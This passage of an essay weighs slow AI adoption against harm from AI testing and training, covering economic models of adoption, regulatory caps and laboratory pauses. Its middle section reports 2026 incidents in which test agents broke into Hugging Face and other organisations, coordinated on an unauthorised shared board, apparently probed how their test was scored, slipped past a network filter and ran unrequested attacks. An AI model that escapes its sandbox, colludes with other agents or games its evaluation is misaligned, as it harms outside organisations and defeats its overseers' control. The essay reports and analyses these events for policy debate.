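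Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition will push companies to abandon caution. Among the driverless car companies, Uber and Cruise took more risks than Waymo, and both dropped out. For competition between countries, they compare AI accidents to nuclear power accidents, which mostly harm the country that runs the reactor. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations. Their analysis excludes military AI, so their argument does not cover one of the main uses that escape civilian approval.

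They want defences that protect the targets of crime. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they trust spam filters and browser warnings more than restrictions on the model. They would guard against biological weapons by screening purchases of the materials.

Defences against AI misuse work only if people adopt them quickly. A hospital that takes two years to approve new security software may face criminals who update their own tools the day a new version comes out. Slow adoption would then make misuse more dangerous, even if it prevented accidents with AI doctors.

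*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly but argues that this is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology. It also questions whether people will stay in control by working alongside AI. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, teams of people and computers could for a while beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the human partner no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case because speed matters so much. The reply answers that AI also far outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not the obstacle.

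### Harm before release

Critics gained a more direct objection in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. It also reported that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

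The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, the company said its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got round a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

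The agents did all this without customers, a licence or public trust. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly affect how an AI company's products reach their users. These agents reached outside organisations directly during testing and training, so slow adoption did not protect those organisations.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these were ordinary security failures. Their essay recommends giving AI only the access it needs, and stricter isolation might have prevented the break-ins. The damage was also far from catastrophic. But on this account, the public's safety depends on security inside the laboratory, which can be bad even if hospitals and builders adopt the laboratory's products slowly.

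More capable models may also need better security. In September the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When is waiting worth the cost?

Even where slow adoption does reduce danger, it also delays benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can switch each sector of its economy to a new, faster-improving technology. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not they use the technology. Society should adopt it in a given sector when

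extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The lasting loss is today's value of everything society would lose by being stuck with the technology.

Suppose there is initially a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, and that any harm would take ten years on average to appear. After ten years without trouble, that chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after twenty to about 3 per cent. Society should therefore begin with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows.

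Surprisingly, the model implies that a faster-improving technology can justify a longer wait. In one example, a sector's new technology starts out 20 per cent more productive than the old one, which improves by 2 per cent a year. The example sets η at one half and assumes that the harm is one and a half times the new technology's output and that society discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. If the new technology improves by 3 per cent a year, the sector should wait about nine years. At 4 per cent it should wait about ten, and at 4.5 per cent about thirteen. The wait lengthens because the harm grows with the technology's power, while a short delay means giving up little compared with a long future of rapid growth.

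These numbers are only an illustration. The model doesn't work if growth is faster than the discount rate, so it doesn't apply to explosive growth of 30 per cent a year unless people value next year's output at less than about three quarters of this year's.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes one assumption and reaches nearly the opposite advice. He supposes that people discover harms by using AI. Under that assumption, society learns nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

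The 2024 manuscript of the paper, Gans (2024), sets this out with two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, a larger harm d. If society adopts AI fully, it learns after one period whether the harm is real, and withdraws AI if it is. The expected value of trying is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight society gives to the second period. The table shows how widely society should adopt AI in the first period if the benefit is 1, the harm is 3 and δ is 0.9. The figures come directly from the model's payoffs, because the manuscript's final formula for reversible adoption has a sign error.

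| Chance that AI is harmful | If society can withdraw it | If society cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| 30% | Everywhere | About 60% of uses |
| 40% | Everywhere | Nowhere |
| 50% | Nowhere | Nowhere |

At a 40 per cent chance of harm, the trial loses money on average in the first period, but it is still worth starting if, and only if, society can stop it.

Together, the two models suggest moving quickly where people can learn only from use and can easily reverse course, and slowly where they can't go back. A hospital can stop using a bad diagnostic program tomorrow, though patients it has already harmed may not recover, but nobody can recall a powerful model once thieves have copied it. Existing rules do almost the reverse of what the models suggest, since drug regulators require years of evidence while AI research needs no approval. Acemoglu and Lensman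 also warn that the sectors where AI is most dangerous to society may not be the riskiest for the companies in them, so companies left to themselves may adopt AI first in the wrong places.

A trial before release might offer a compromise. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator should either allow a system's immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They think taxes on harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see their beliefs. But a trial is a safe way to learn only if the AI stays inside it, which OpenAI's agents failed to do in July.

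*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. Evidence about the technology comes both from its use and from the passage of time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it has more to gain from success, or less to lose from harm, than society does. The paper recommends a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company pays no penalty while it stays below the cap.

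It can be proved that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the company privately knows and however biased it is within the proof's assumptions. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap, it probably knows something bad about the technology, and society benefits from its restraint too. Of the policies that offer this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

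The proof does not establish where the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. In June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought a 2023 public letter calling for a pause had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

### Pauses inside the laboratories

After the July attack, AI companies slowed some of the work that approval rules don't cover. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

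After the incident in September, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

| | Company's pause | Public approval |
|---|---|---|
| What it delays | Training, testing or releasing a model | A particular use, such as prescribing |
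| Who decides | The company | An agency, legislature or court |
| How long it lasts | Often a few weeks | Months or years |
| Whom it binds | Only that company | Everyone in the country who wants that use |

A pause can prevent harm at a stage that public approval does not affect, but a pause of a few weeks barely slows progress. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 8 per cent in two weeks, so a short pause is useful mostly for what the company fixes during it.

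Rivals can also carry on when one company pauses. Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's wider pause. Competition can also weaken a company's promises. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over competitors. In September Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but the companies would still choose their own limits.

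Governments could slow every laboratory at once by restricting computing power. If chips and software together doubled the effective computing available for AI each year, a tax that halved the supply of computing power would set the laboratories back by one year. Cutting the supply by 99 per cent would set them back by between six and seven years, which is less than the ten and a half years an average medicine spends in clinical trials and review.
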